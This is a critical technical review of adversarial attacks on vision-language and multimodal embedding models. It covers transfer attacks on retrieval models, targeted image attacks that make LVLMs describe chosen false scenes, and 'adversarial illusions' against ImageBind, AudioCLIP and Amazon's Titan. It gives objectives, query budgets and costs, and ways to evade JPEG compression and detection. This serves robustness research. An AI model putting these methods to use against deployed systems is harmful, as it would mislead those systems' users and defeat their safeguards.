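Most transferred attacks also leave a correct caption in the top ten. At R@10, the success rate of SGA from ALBEF is 16.48% on TCL and 9.04% on CLIP (ViT). At R@1, rates are higher on the larger MSCOCO test set (58.56% on TCL and 57.06% on CLIP), where a correct caption has more competitors for first place. Even there, changing one word per caption accounts for 44.94% on CLIP.

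### What makes SGA transfer

Lu and colleagues varied the number of captions and the number of image sizes separately, with ALBEF as the surrogate and TCL as the victim. The success rate was 40.04% with one caption, 45.52% with two, and 45.94% with five. It was 34.04% with the image at its original size only, 44.57% with three sizes, and 45.94% with five, then fell slightly with seven. Adding image sizes therefore raised the success rate about twice as much as adding captions, although Lu and colleagues' explanation concentrates on the captions. Even at a single size, SGA succeeds more than twice as often as Co-Attack, so part of the improvement must come from something else, perhaps from attacking the separate embeddings instead of the joint one.

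The order of the steps makes little difference. Starting and ending with the image gave a success rate of 45.84%, against 45.42% for the standard order. A further round of image and text changes raised the rate to 48.37% but required twice as much computation.

Ren and colleagues found that the last text step can make the attack transfer less well. It pushed the altered pairs further apart on the surrogate, ALBEF, from an average cosine of −0.083 to −0.093, but lowered the success rate on the victim, CLIP (ViT), from 35.71% to 32.39%. This is fairly direct evidence of overfitting to the surrogate. The last text step doesn't always reduce transfer, since two later attacks lost a point or two on TCL when Ren and colleagues removed it.

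### Captioning and grounding

Lu and colleagues took adversarial images computed to disrupt retrieval in ALBEF and used them to attack BLIP, a model that writes captions. They measured the damage with CIDEr, which scores a generated caption by its overlap with human ones. BLIP's score on MSCOCO fell from 133.3 on clean images to 125.5 with Co-Attack and 116.0 with SGA. Of the study's experiments, this one is closest to an attack on an LVLM, because BLIP writes text and the attacker changes only the image. The 13% drop with SGA suggests that the captions became somewhat worse but still broadly described the scene.

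For visual grounding, the surrogate and victim models were both versions of ALBEF. Accuracy on the RefCOCO+ validation set fell from 58.46% to 54.26% with Co-Attack and to 53.55% with SGA, so the new method's advantage was less than a point.

### Later attacks on the same benchmark

Attacks from 2025 and 2026 use different image budgets, so their headline figures are hard to compare. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (2025) uses the same 2/255 budget as SGA, while *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026) allows 8/255. All the attacks in the table below change one word per caption. The figures for SADCA and for SGA at 8/255 come from *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, in which Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) present SADCA.

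| Attack | Image budget | Image steps | ALBEF to TCL | ALBEF to CLIP (ViT) | CLIP (ViT) to ALBEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 2/255 | 10 | 45.42 | 33.38 | 13.40 |
| SimVLA | 2/255 | 10 | 63.65 | 52.52 | 22.00 |
| SGA | 8/255 | 10 | 87.88 | 36.69 | 22.42 |
| DeBias-Attack | 8/255 | 8 | 97.68 | 70.06 | 61.52 |
| SADCA | 8/255 | 50 | 98.52 | 81.10 | 87.07 |

Ren and colleagues' method, SimVLA (short for Simple Vision-Language Attack), has the highest success rates at the original budget. It drops SGA's last text step and picks the word to replace by comparing the caption with the image instead of with the original caption. Restoring the old way of picking the word lowers the success rate on CLIP (ViT) by 11 points, more than half of SimVLA's lead over SGA. Much of the progress on CLIP at this budget therefore comes from choosing words better. Ren and colleagues' budget tests fit this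 reading. Replacing a second word raises the success rate on CLIP from 52.52% to 69.33%, while quadrupling the image budget raises it only to 63.31%.

A larger image budget is enough to carry SGA from ALBEF to TCL, but barely helps it on CLIP. The attacks that do well on CLIP at 8/255 also change how they search. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, blame weak transfer on gradient directions that reflect the surrogate more than the picture. Their DeBias-Attack estimates such a direction r from a nearly contentless image, the average of the whole data set plus noise. It then removes most of the matching part from the ordinary gradient g:

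$$g_{\text{corr}}=g-0.9\,\frac{\max(\langle g,r\rangle,0)}{\|r\|^2}\,r.$$

The brackets ⟨g, r⟩ denote the dot product, so the correction applies only where the two directions agree.

SADCA has the highest transfer rates of these attacks. It alternates between text and image five times, moving the image away from its own captions and towards 20 randomly chosen wrong captions. It also works on random crops and other variations of the image. Some of its lead comes from the extra steps and variations. When Li and colleagues gave SA-AET, an attack from 2025, the same 50 steps and a standard set of image transformations, its success rate from ALBEF to CLIP (ViT) rose from 55.58% to 75.71%, about five points below SADCA's.

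These retrieval rates still combine image and text changes. Ren and colleagues and Li and colleagues also showed the altered pairs to chat models and asked whether picture and caption matched, but "no" can be the right answer if the new word has made the caption false. Captioning is a cleaner test because BLIP receives only the picture. With a budget of 8/255, images computed on ALBEF lower BLIP's CIDEr score from 133.3 to 91.4 when made with SGA and to 50.3 when made with SADCA. With a larger budget and a better search, altered images can therefore seriously degrade the performance of a model that was not used to compute them, although the attacker does not control what the wrong captions describe.

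## Zhao et al. 2023: making a model describe a scene that is not there

Zhao and colleagues wanted to replace a model's true description of a picture with a false one they had chosen. In one example, the picture shows an avocado-shaped armchair, and the target text is "a hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911". After the attack, a captioning model gives the caption "a pencil drawing of sports car".

The attacker has only black-box access to the victim model and can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, four times the limit that Zhang, Yi and Sang used. The attacker cannot change the question that accompanies the image, so this attack does not use the word changes that accounted for much of the effect in the retrieval experiments.

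The clean images are photographs from ImageNet, a collection for testing classifiers. For each one, Zhao and colleagues drew a target text at random from the MSCOCO captions, so that it would be unrelated to the picture. They attacked six models, all from 2023 or earlier, and for the main results always asked "what is the content of this image?" Four of the models (BLIP-2, Img2Prompt, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4) use a large language model to write the answer, which makes this study the first of the five to test LVLMs. The other two are BLIP, a much smaller captioning model, and UniDiffuser, a diffusion model that turns images into text and text into images.

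### Three objectives

The attacker's simplest option is to move the image towards the target text in the embedding space of an open model such as CLIP. Let x be the clean image, x′ the altered one and c\* the target text, and let f and g be the surrogate's image and text encoders, with every embedding scaled to length 1. The objective is then

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} f(x')^\top g(c^{*}).$$

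Zhao and colleagues call this MF-it, for matching image and text features. It is the targeted attack from the first section, with a sentence as the target.

Their second objective, MF-ii, matches image to image. The attacker gives the target text to a text-to-image generator h (Stable Diffusion in the main experiments) and uses the resulting picture as the destination:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} f(x')^\top f\big(h(c^{*})\big).$$

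The attacker needs no gradients from the generator, so a commercial service such as Midjourney would also work. Zhao and colleagues optimized both objectives with 100 steps of PGD on the surrogate, and computing one image took them less than a second.

The third objective, MF-tt, uses the victim itself. If p(x′, q) is the victim's reply to the image x′ and the question q, the attacker maximises the similarity between that reply and the target text:

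$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} F(x'),\qquad F(x')=g\big(p(x',q)\big)^\top g(c^{*}).$$

With N random changes δₙ, the gradient estimate described in the first section is

$$\nabla F(x')\approx\frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[F(x'+\sigma\delta_n)-F(x')\big]\,\delta_n.$$

When σ is small and F is smooth, the bracket is roughly σ times the slope of F in the direction δₙ. If the coordinates of δₙ are independent with variance 1, the weighted average approaches the true gradient as N grows.

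Zhao and colleagues used eight steps with 100 random changes per step. Counting the unmodified image at each step, that makes about 808 queries for one picture. The resulting gradient estimate is very rough. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about √(100/150,528), or 0.026, even if F is smooth, compared with typically 0.0026 for a single random direction. In practice F isn't smooth, because a small change often leaves the reply unchanged and so gives the attacker no information. That may be why Zhao and colleagues made the random changes large. With their setting of σ = 8, about a third of the pixel values in a query image change by more than 8 levels, so the query images exceed the limit on pixel changes that the final image stays within.

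*B-AVIBench* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2024), a robustness benchmark for LVLMs, cites this study as an example of query attacks that need the victim model's output probabilities, but MF-tt needs only the text of the reply. The number of queries is a more serious obstacle to the attack, since a commercial provider charges for each one and could notice hundreds of near-identical pictures.

### What the CLIP score measures

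Zhao and colleagues report all their results as CLIP scores, a name they use for two measurements. When they test an attack on the surrogate, the score is the cosine similarity between the altered image and the target text. When they test it on a victim, they compare the victim's reply with the target text, using the text encoders of five versions of CLIP, and average the results.

Only the rise above the score for clean photographs can be read as an effect of the attack. The victims' replies to clean photographs, which have nothing to do with the target text, already score between 0.388 and 0.461, presumably because any two short descriptions of pictures have something in common. A score of 0.4 therefore does not mean that 40% of attacks succeeded. The level also depends on the encoder. LLaVA's replies to clean images score 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.437 with another. Even a good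 paraphrase of the target would score less than 1, and the study gives no score for the victims' descriptions of a genuine picture of the target scene.

### Transfer and queries compared

The next table gives the average scores of the victim models' replies against the target text. The last two columns give the rise from the clean score to the MF-ii score, and the further rise when MF-tt continues from the MF-ii image.

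| Victim | Clean | MF-it | MF-ii | MF-ii plus queries | Gain from MF-ii | Gain from queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 | 0.305 | 0.091 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 | 0.298 | 0.043 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 | 0.105 | 0.092 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 | 0.015 | 0.315 |
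| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 | 0.012 | 0.142 |

Transfer works very well on BLIP and UniDiffuser, the two models without a large language model. On BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, transfer and queries contribute about equally. On Img2Prompt and LLaVA, transferred images barely change the score, and queries account for more than 90% of the gain.

MF-ii is an attack on embeddings in the sense Xu and colleagues meant when they cited this study. MF-tt differs in that it uses embeddings only to compare two sentences, and it adjusts the picture according to the victim's finished reply. It would therefore work the same way whether the weakness lay in the vision encoder, the projector or the language model. The LLaVA result shows that small changes to a picture can alter what LLaVA writes, but it gives almost no support to the idea that moving a surrogate's embedding is enough to alter it.

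The table doesn't include queries without a transferred starting image. On UniDiffuser, Zhao and colleagues tried different ways of dividing the budget between the two methods, and a combination did better than either alone. An MF-ii image may therefore be a useful starting point even when it has not yet changed the reply. The scoring also favors the query stage, which directly raises the similarity between two text embeddings, and the CLIP score measures that similarity. But the gain on LLaVA is similar with all five text encoders, between 0.119 and 0.156, so the attack didn't merely exploit the quirks of one encoder.

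Zhao and colleagues say that transfer depends heavily on how similar the victim is to the surrogate, but the LLaVA result doesn't fit this well. LLaVA takes its encoder from CLIP, while MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 use another one called EVA, according to Zhang, Shao and colleagues' list of model components. If the surrogate was CLIP, LLaVA should have been easier to attack than the other two, but it wasn't. A likely reason is that MF-ii matches CLIP's class token, which LLaVA leaves out.

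*V-Attack* (2025) found similarly poor transfer in a question-answering test, apparently also on LLaVA. MF-it scored 0.026 and MF-ii 0.066, while M-Attack, a later transfer method that uses random resizing and cropping, scored 0.363 and V-Attack's own method scored 0.453. These scores come from a different task and can't be compared with those in the table, but they suggest that the low transfer rate reflects a weakness of MF-ii more than any special robustness in LLaVA. Zhang et al. (2025) later extended transfer attacks to commercial models.

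### Replies that mix two scenes

Zhao and colleagues print several conversations with MiniGPT-4, which show individual replies rather than an average score. In one, the picture shows a monkey with a lightsaber, and the target is an astronaut riding a horse in the sky. MiniGPT-4 describes the astronaut and the horse, and when asked how the picture makes people feel, it talks about reaching for the stars.

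Other replies keep part of the original image. For a picture of a fish caught in a net, with the target "a teen riding a skateboard next to some stairs", the reply is "a person riding a skateboard through a mesh fence". The skateboarder comes from the target, while the mesh is probably left over from the net. For a picture of an iguana on grass, with a target of a group of people playing a game, the reply describes a group of people having a picnic on the grass. Zhao and colleagues also describe their failures on LLaVA as replies between the clean description and the target. They found that running the attack for more steps within the same perturbation budget could correct these failures.

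Random noise can also undo the attack. Without added noise, a model described one attacked image of sunflowers as "a red and black bird sitting on top of a tree branch". Noise with a standard deviation of 0.025, or about 6 steps in 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, changed the description to a bird on a sunflower, and stronger noise brought back a description of three sunflowers. Zhao and colleagues saved their images in a format without compression to avoid weakening the attack, and fed the files directly to the models. They left pictures taken by a camera, which a robot would see, to future work.

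### Why matching the text transfers worse

MF-it aims straight at the target text, yet MF-ii beats it on every victim in the table. The lead is 0.079 on MiniGPT-4 and 0.044 on UniDiffuser, and close to nothing on LLaVA and Img2Prompt, where neither method has much effect. (The MF-it scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical for all five text encoders, so one of those rows is probably a copying mistake.)

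The order is reversed on the surrogate, where MF-it scores higher than MF-ii. Zhao and colleagues altered 50,000 photographs and measured how similar each image was to its target text. With one version of CLIP, the unrelated clean photographs averaged 0.142, and the pictures that Stable Diffusion made from the target texts averaged 0.313. The MF-ii images averaged 0.302, close to the generated pictures. The MF-it images averaged 0.570, so by CLIP's measure they matched the text far better than pictures that actually showed the scene.

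Zhao and colleagues take the higher score on the surrogate and the lower one on the victims as a sign of overfitting, which seems plausible. A similarity of 0.570 is far above what CLIP gives to an ordinary picture of the scene, so the search has probably found pixel patterns that exploit how this one model compares images with text. There is no reason to expect another model to respond to them in the same way. MF-ii optimises the image towards the embedding of a real picture, and a separately trained encoder is more likely to respond to the features that produce that embedding.

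Zhao and colleagues also had a reason to doubt MF-it in advance. They cite research suggesting that vision-language models treat a sentence rather like a bag of words, responding much more to which words occur than to how they fit together. Similarity between an image and a sentence would then be an unreliable guide to whether the image shows what the sentence describes. They did not test this explanation, for instance by scrambling the word order of the targets, and overfitting alone would produce the same results. If this explanation is right, it also affects their measurements, because a CLIP text encoder might give a high score to a reply that mentions the right objects in the wrong relation.

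One weakness of MF-ii is that it depends on a single generated picture. In *SGHA-Attack*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that one picture captures only one appearance of the target, and that the search can become sensitive to the choice of picture. Their attack generates a pool of pictures from the target text, keeps those closest to the text according to the surrogate model, and aims at a weighted mixture of them. It also matches features from intermediate layers of the encoder, whereas MF-ii uses only the final embedding.

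### Does the score show an effect on the victim?

When Zhang, Jha and colleagues objected that alignment with a target doesn't prove an effect on the output, they were criticising this study.

The objection applies to the surrogate test, which compares images with texts and involves no victim model, but not to the main results, which score the victims' replies. MF-it has by far the better alignment in the surrogate test but the weaker effect on the victims, which illustrates the danger that Zhang, Jha and colleagues describe.

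A narrower version of the objection still holds, because Zhao and colleagues report only average similarities, whereas Zhang, Jha and colleagues count an attack as successful when a classifier assigns the output to the chosen target. Suppose a reply that describes the target scores 0.85 and one that ignores it scores 0.388. LLaVA's average of 0.542 would arise if a third of the attacks succeeded completely and the rest failed, or if every reply moved slightly closer to the target but none described it. These cases would matter very differently to anyone using the model, but the published averages don't distinguish between them.

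Zhang, Jha and colleagues add that Zhao and colleagues tested no defences, which is correct, and that saving an image as a JPEG defeats such attacks. They base the JPEG claim on a test of their own altered images, which they made with a different attack, but the sensitivity to noise makes the claim believable.

### Changing the scene or one object in it

*Replace-then-Perturb* (Jang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) argues that attacks on a whole-image embedding produce inconsistent answers. In its first example, a picture of a desk contains an apple among books and pencils, and the attacker wants the model to report a baseball instead. Pulling the embedding of the entire image towards "a baseball" may get the model to mention one, but this target contains no information about where the baseball should be or what surrounds it, so follow-up questions expose the attack.

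They illustrate this with LLaVA 1.5. When the attack aimed to turn the number 31 into a safety helmet, the model described the helmet but also a person's head, presumably because helmets are usually pictured on heads. When it aimed to turn a phone into boxing gloves, the model still described the man as focused on his phone.

Their remedy is to build a better target picture. A segmentation model finds the object to be replaced, and an inpainting model fills the gap with the new one, leaving the rest of the scene alone. The attack then makes the patch tokens of the altered image resemble those of the edited picture:

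$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|E(x')-E(x_{\text{edited}})\big\|,$$

where E gives the patch tokens. Since each patch token belongs to a place in the picture, the target now specifies what should appear where. A further method, Contrastive-Adv, adds random rotations, flips and changes of size, along with a term that pushes the image away from its original features.

To test this, Jang and colleagues wrote 1,001 questions about 100 images. The answers to about half of them should change when the object changes, and the rest should stay the same. For the questions whose answer should change, the table below gives the percentage of LLaVA 1.5's replies that were at least as close, in word overlap, to the answer for the edited picture as to the answer for the original. Five models supplied the reference answers by majority vote.

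| Budget | Whole-image embedding | Edited picture, same optimiser | Edited picture, Contrastive-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 43.5 | 38.3 | 45.7 |
| 8/255 | 55.3 | 50.5 | 64.9 |
| 16/255 | 60.7 | 62.5 | 76.8 |

At the budget Zhao and colleagues used, replacing only the target picture makes the attack slightly worse. The improvement appears only with Contrastive-Adv, which Jang and colleagues did not apply to the whole-image attack because the method works on patch tokens. The experiment therefore supports the new search method more than the criticism that motivated it.

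Questions whose answers should stay the same test more directly whether an attack spoils the rest of the scene. On these, Jang and colleagues found nearly identical similarity scores for all three methods, so they ranked the methods instead. The whole-image attack came last by a small margin, with an average rank of 1.35. The edited picture averaged 1.24 with the same optimiser and 1.29 with Contrastive-Adv. The main evidence for the claim that whole-image attacks produce inconsistent answers is therefore the printed examples.

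Jang and colleagues also didn't run any of the three attacks described here. They group Zhao and colleagues' work with the whole-image methods, but their baseline follows a different study and pulls the class-token embedding towards a short phrase. This baseline is close to MF-it, the weakest of the three attacks. MF-ii targets a complete picture, which at least contains a coherent scene, and MF-tt doesn't target an image embedding.

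Zhao and colleagues also have a different goal from Jang and colleagues. They try to replace the whole scene, so an answer that keeps the original background is a failure for them but a success for Jang and colleagues. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate tasks, called global and fine-grained attacks. Its fine-grained attack targets the Q-Former, a projector that BLIP-2 and related models use to condense an image into 32 vectors before the language model receives it. The attack moves the vectors towards the target text and keeps those unrelated to it close to their clean values, so that a model can get the colour of a pedestrian's coat wrong and still describe the road correctly.

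## Bagdasaryan et al. 2024: aligning an image or sound with any chosen text

Zhao and colleagues' MF-it pulled a picture towards a sentence in one model's embedding space, in the hope that other models would respond. Zhang, Jha and colleagues used nearly the same objective, but mostly on the encoder that the victim itself uses, and they applied it to sounds as well as pictures. (Xu and colleagues' name for the study, Bagdasaryan et al., matches the publisher's citation, which lists the four researchers alphabetically.)

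Bagdasaryan et al. use the term *adversarial illusion* for an image or sound with a small perturbation that brings its embedding close to that of an unrelated target in another modality (another kind of data). The attacker chooses the target, usually a text.

### One space for pictures, sounds and words

CLIP's embedding space holds images and text. Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023), in *ImageBind*, added sound, depth maps, thermal images and readings from motion sensors. They had no data set with all six together, so they trained on pairs that always include an image or video, such as a clip and its soundtrack. The same kind of contrastive loss that CLIP uses moves the sound of barking towards pictures of dogs. The word "dog" already lies near those pictures, so the sound ends up near the word, although training never paired a sound with a text. On a test of everyday sounds in 50 classes,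 ImageBind picked the right class name 66.9% of the time.

Girdhar and colleagues built ImageBind with image and text encoders from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and kept those encoders frozen. Anyone who alters a picture to fool ImageBind is therefore attacking an OpenCLIP image encoder.

*Extending CLIP to Image, Text and Audio* (Guzhov, Raue and colleagues, 2021) presents AudioCLIP, which adds a sound encoder to a convolutional CLIP (ResNet-50). Guzhov and colleagues trained it on labelled YouTube clips, first adjusting only the sound encoder to fit CLIP's existing space, then training all three encoders together, which changed the space.

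### Closer than a true match

Let θ₁ be the encoder for the attacker's image or sound x, and θ₂ the encoder for the target y. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ 1-\cos\big(\theta_1(x+\delta),\,\theta_2(y)\big)$$

by PGD. Zhang, Jha and colleagues ran 7,500 steps, although the notes that they published with their code put the number needed to fool most models below 50. They took 100 photographs from ImageNet and gave each a randomly chosen wrong label as its target, written as "A photo of a …". An attack succeeds if the target is closer to the altered image than any other label is. The table gives the average cosine similarity, which they call alignment, and how often the label ranks first, in percent.

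| Image and label | ImageBind, alignment | ImageBind, label first | AudioCLIP, alignment | AudioCLIP, label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, correct label | 0.29 | 67 | 0.14 | 27 |
| Clean image, target label | 0.09 | 0 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Altered by 1/255, target label | 0.57 | 93 | 0.36 | 90 |
| Altered by 4/255, target label | 0.87 | 100 | 0.65 | 100 |
| Altered by 16/255, target label | 0.96 | 100 | 0.78 | 100 |

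A change of one step in 255, the smallest that an ordinary image file can record, makes the picture twice as well aligned with the wrong label as an untouched picture is with the right one. A change of 16 steps makes it more than three times as well aligned.

Natural alignment is low because contrastive training compares similarities with one another. A true pair with a similarity of 0.29 keeps the loss low enough if the false pairs are near 0.09, so training leaves a wide gap between the embeddings of a picture and its caption. An attacker can therefore alter an image so that its embedding is closer to a chosen text than a matching picture's would normally be.

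How far into it the image goes matters for tasks that the attacker never saw. Suppose that the image's embedding makes an angle α with the target's. A rival text that lies more than 2α from the target must lie more than α from the image, so it cannot outrank the target. If c is the cosine of α, this covers every rival whose cosine with the target is below

$$\cos 2\alpha = 2c^2-1.$$

The average alignment at 16/255 is 0.955, which gives a bound of 0.83. The target then beats any text that is not very similar to it, including texts added to the collection later. The natural level of 0.29 gives a bound of −0.83, which rules out almost no texts. An attack can still succeed without this guarantee, as it does 93% of the time at 1/255, but then success depends on which other labels are in the list.

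The geometry of the embeddings is enough to predict the results of classification and search, which only compare vectors. A generator's response has to be tested, because the generator computes something new from the vector. It may also never have processed an image embedding so close to a text embedding, because natural images don't produce them.

### Generated pictures and generated text

To test image generation, the researchers used BindDiffusion, which generates an image from an ImageBind embedding, and classified the results with a separate image classifier. For illusions made at 16/255, the attacker's label was the classifier's top prediction 64% of the time and among its top five 92% of the time. The original label was the top prediction 0% of the time and among the top five 1% of the time.

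BindDiffusion did worse on unaltered photographs than on the illusions, producing a picture with the correct label only 42% of the time. The illusions may do better because a label's text describes little besides the class, while a photograph's embedding also reflects the background and the pose. The researchers write that they evaluated only photographs that BindDiffusion could reproduce correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the 42%.

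When the same classifier received the illusions directly, it gave 77% of them their original label, compared with 85% of the clean photographs, and gave none the attacker's label. The perturbation therefore works on ImageBind's encoder and on whatever uses its output, but hardly affects an unrelated network.

For text, Bagdasaryan et al. used PandaGPT, a language model that answers questions about ImageBind embeddings and so counts as an LVLM. In one example, they aligned a photograph of a man in a suit with the text "a man in a prison cell". PandaGPT then described a man behind a fence, peering through a hole in the gate, which suggests confinement but doesn't mention a prison.

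Their conference slides give a success rate of 68% for generated text. According to the notes on the code, the test used thermal images aligned with the words "criminal with a gun", and ChatGPT judged whether each of PandaGPT's replies described "anything unsafe". A reply about a fire would count as a success, so 68% is an upper limit on how often PandaGPT described the chosen scene.

This is the study's only measurement on an LVLM, and PandaGPT suits the attack unusually well because, unlike LLaVA, it uses the same embedding that the attack changes.

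### Sounds

The sound experiments used 100 recordings for classification and 100 for retrieval, which means matching a recording to its caption. The figures are the percentage of cases where the attacker's text ranked first. The top row instead shows how often ImageBind ranked the correct text first for clean recordings.

| Budget | ImageBind, classification | ImageBind, retrieval | AudioCLIP, classification | AudioCLIP, retrieval |
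|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, correct text | 23 | 13 | – | – |
| 0.005 | 13 | 1 | 93 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 67 | 48 | 98 | 95 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

AudioCLIP looks far weaker at the smallest budget, but the two models' budgets are in different units. AudioCLIP takes the sound wave itself, while ImageBind takes a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each pitch is at each moment. The perturbation for ImageBind changes those loudness values. An attacker who wants to send ImageBind a recording would still have to find a sound that produces the altered spectrogram.

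ImageBind was never trained on paired sound and text, yet the attack succeeds almost every time at 0.05, so emergent alignment gives no protection. In one demonstration, Zhang, Jha and colleagues aligned a recording of a barking dog with the words "a classical concert" and passed its embedding to an image generator. As the cosine similarity rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the generated pictures changed until they showed a concert. The attacker needed neither an image nor access to the generator.

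### Transfer between related encoders

In all these results, the attacker has the victim's encoder. To test transfer, the researchers computed illusions on one encoder with 300 steps at 16/255 and tried them on others. The table gives the success rates for image classification, in percent.

| Surrogate | ImageBind | OpenCLIP (ViT) | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100 | 0 | 0 |
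| OpenCLIP (ViT) | 100 | – | 1 | 0 |
| AudioCLIP | 0 | 0 | – | 92 |
| OpenCLIP (ResNet-50) | 0 | 0 | 88 | – |
| Both OpenCLIP models | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |

The 100% result between ImageBind and the OpenCLIP transformer is weak evidence that illusions transfer between separately trained models, because ImageBind's image encoder is itself a frozen OpenCLIP transformer, of size ViT-H. If the surrogate was also a ViT-H, the two encoders are the same network and the test was effectively white-box. The result is still useful to an attacker, who can compute illusions against ImageBind without downloading it.

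The AudioCLIP column has a similar history. The researchers used a partly trained version, whose sound embeddings Guzhov and colleagues describe as compatible with the original CLIP. This suggests that its image encoder had changed little, if at all. The illusions did not transfer to the fully trained version. Further training on sound and video was enough to stop the transfer, though nobody intended it as a defence. It did not make the encoder itself robust, since an attacker with AudioCLIP's own weights still reached 100%.

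Illusions made with a single surrogate model transferred between transformers and convolutional networks 0% or 1% of the time. Lu and colleagues' images transferred slightly better from ALBEF to CLIP (10.92%), but their attack only had to make the victim model give a wrong answer, while an illusion has to produce one particular label.

The bottom row of the table comes from an ensemble, which averages the objective over K surrogates:

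$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[1-\cos\big(\theta_1^{(k)}(x+\delta),\,\theta_2^{(k)}(y)\big)\Big].$$

The slides summarise this row as a 97.5% success rate against all victim models, which is the average of the four figures. Two of the four victims are the surrogates themselves, and the other two, at 100% and 90%, are each closely related to one surrogate. The ensemble shows that a single perturbation can fool two quite different encoders at once. Only the test on Amazon's model bears on whether it would also fool a third, unrelated encoder.

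### Amazon's Titan

Titan is a commercial encoder whose weights and training data Amazon has not published. A customer sends an image or a text and receives its embedding. This gives an attacker more information than Zhao and colleagues had when they queried chat models, because the attacker can compute the exact cosine similarity after every query.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues adapted an existing method called the Square attack. It changes randomly placed squares of the picture and keeps a change if it improves the score. Writing f(x′, y) for the cosine similarity between the altered image x′ and the text y, and N for a set of wrong labels that the attacker does *not* want, the search minimises

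$$-f(x',y)+\log\sum_{z\in N}e^{f(x',z)}.$$

The second term pushes the image away from the other labels. (A preprint of the study prints this term with the opposite sign, which would reward closeness to them and must be a misprint.)

They first treated two open models as if they were closed, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and at most 100,000 queries per image. The attack on classification succeeded 98% of the time on ImageBind, after an average of 18,942 queries, and 100% of the time on AudioCLIP, after an average of 4,112. They stopped each search as soon as the label changed, which left the average alignment on ImageBind at 0.26, slightly below that of a true match. Although the attack on classification nearly always succeeded, the attacker's label was not the classifier's top prediction for any of the pictures that BindDiffusion generated from these embeddings. When the researchers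 let every search run to 100,000 queries, alignment rose to 0.37 and the generated picture matched the attacker's label 38% of the time.

Bagdasaryan et al. tested 50 images on Titan, and queries alone succeeded for 30% of them. They then started each search from an illusion computed on open surrogate models. Only 3% of these illusions worked on Titan directly, but starting from them raised the success rate to 42%. That is 21 successes instead of 15, a difference that could be partly chance.

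Amazon charged $0.00006 per image, and the researchers put the average cost for 100 images at $125.51 without the warm start and $108.11 with it. The number of queries per image follows:

$$\frac{125.51}{100\times 0.00006}\approx 20{,}900,\qquad \frac{108.11}{100\times 0.00006}\approx 18{,}000.$$

These averages probably understate how many queries the attack needs. If the 70% of searches that failed had all run to the limit of 100,000 queries, the average would be at least 70,000. Either the researchers stopped the Titan searches earlier or they averaged only over the successes. The attack is still cheap at Amazon's price, but at the $0.0025 per query that they quote for a Google embedding service, 20,900 queries would cost about $52 per image.

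Titan also differs from the open models in how far the embeddings moved. The illusions' average alignment with the target was 0.40 without the warm start and 0.42 with it, below the 0.47 of a true pair on Titan. The researchers tested only classification. They suggest that Titan may derive partly from CLIP, or that a warm start helps even on unrelated encoders. Direct transfer was only 3%, so the evidence for either explanation is thin.

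### JPEG compression and an attack that expects it

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people barely notice, and adversarial perturbations consist largely of such detail. When Zhang, Jha and colleagues compressed their illusions before encoding them, the attack's success rate in classification fell from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and to 27% on AudioCLIP.

An attacker who expects the compression can include it in the search. JPEG's rounding has no useful gradient, so the researchers replaced it with a smooth approximation and ran PGD through that. After real compression, the new illusions succeeded 88% of the time on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP. Without compression, they succeeded 72% and 98% of the time, respectively.

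Illusions that evade the defense are less closely aligned with their targets, which these rates don't show. On ImageBind, their alignment after compression was 0.40, about half the 0.77 that an ordinary illusion had before compression in the same experiment. That is enough to change a label. Many of these images would probably fail against generators, given that the query attack reached 38% at an alignment of 0.37, but the researchers did not test this.

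The researchers also tried to detect illusions by comparing an image's embedding with those of slightly changed copies, such as blurred or mirrored ones. On ImageBind, clean images had an average similarity of 0.88 to their copies and illusions 0.37, so a simple threshold would catch most illusions. JPEG-resistant illusions scored 0.78, and the researchers conclude that these evade the detector because their range overlaps with that of clean images. That conclusion is too strong for AudioCLIP. Under mirroring, clean images scored 0.97 (standard deviation 0.02) and the resistant illusions 0.71 (standard deviation 0.07), which leaves little overlap. An attacker could presumably include mirroring in the search as well, but the illusion would then align even less closely with its target.

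Bagdasaryan et al. expected that retraining an encoder to withstand perturbations would reduce its accuracy too much, but did not test this. They also argue that no guarantee based on pixel distance can be right, because changes above 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) can leave a picture looking the same, while changes below 0.3 can turn it into a different one. This means pixel distance can't perfectly define similarity, but a guarantee that covered only changes up to 32/255 (about 0.13) would still stop all the study's attacks on ordinary photographs.

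### Redrawing the picture before encoding it

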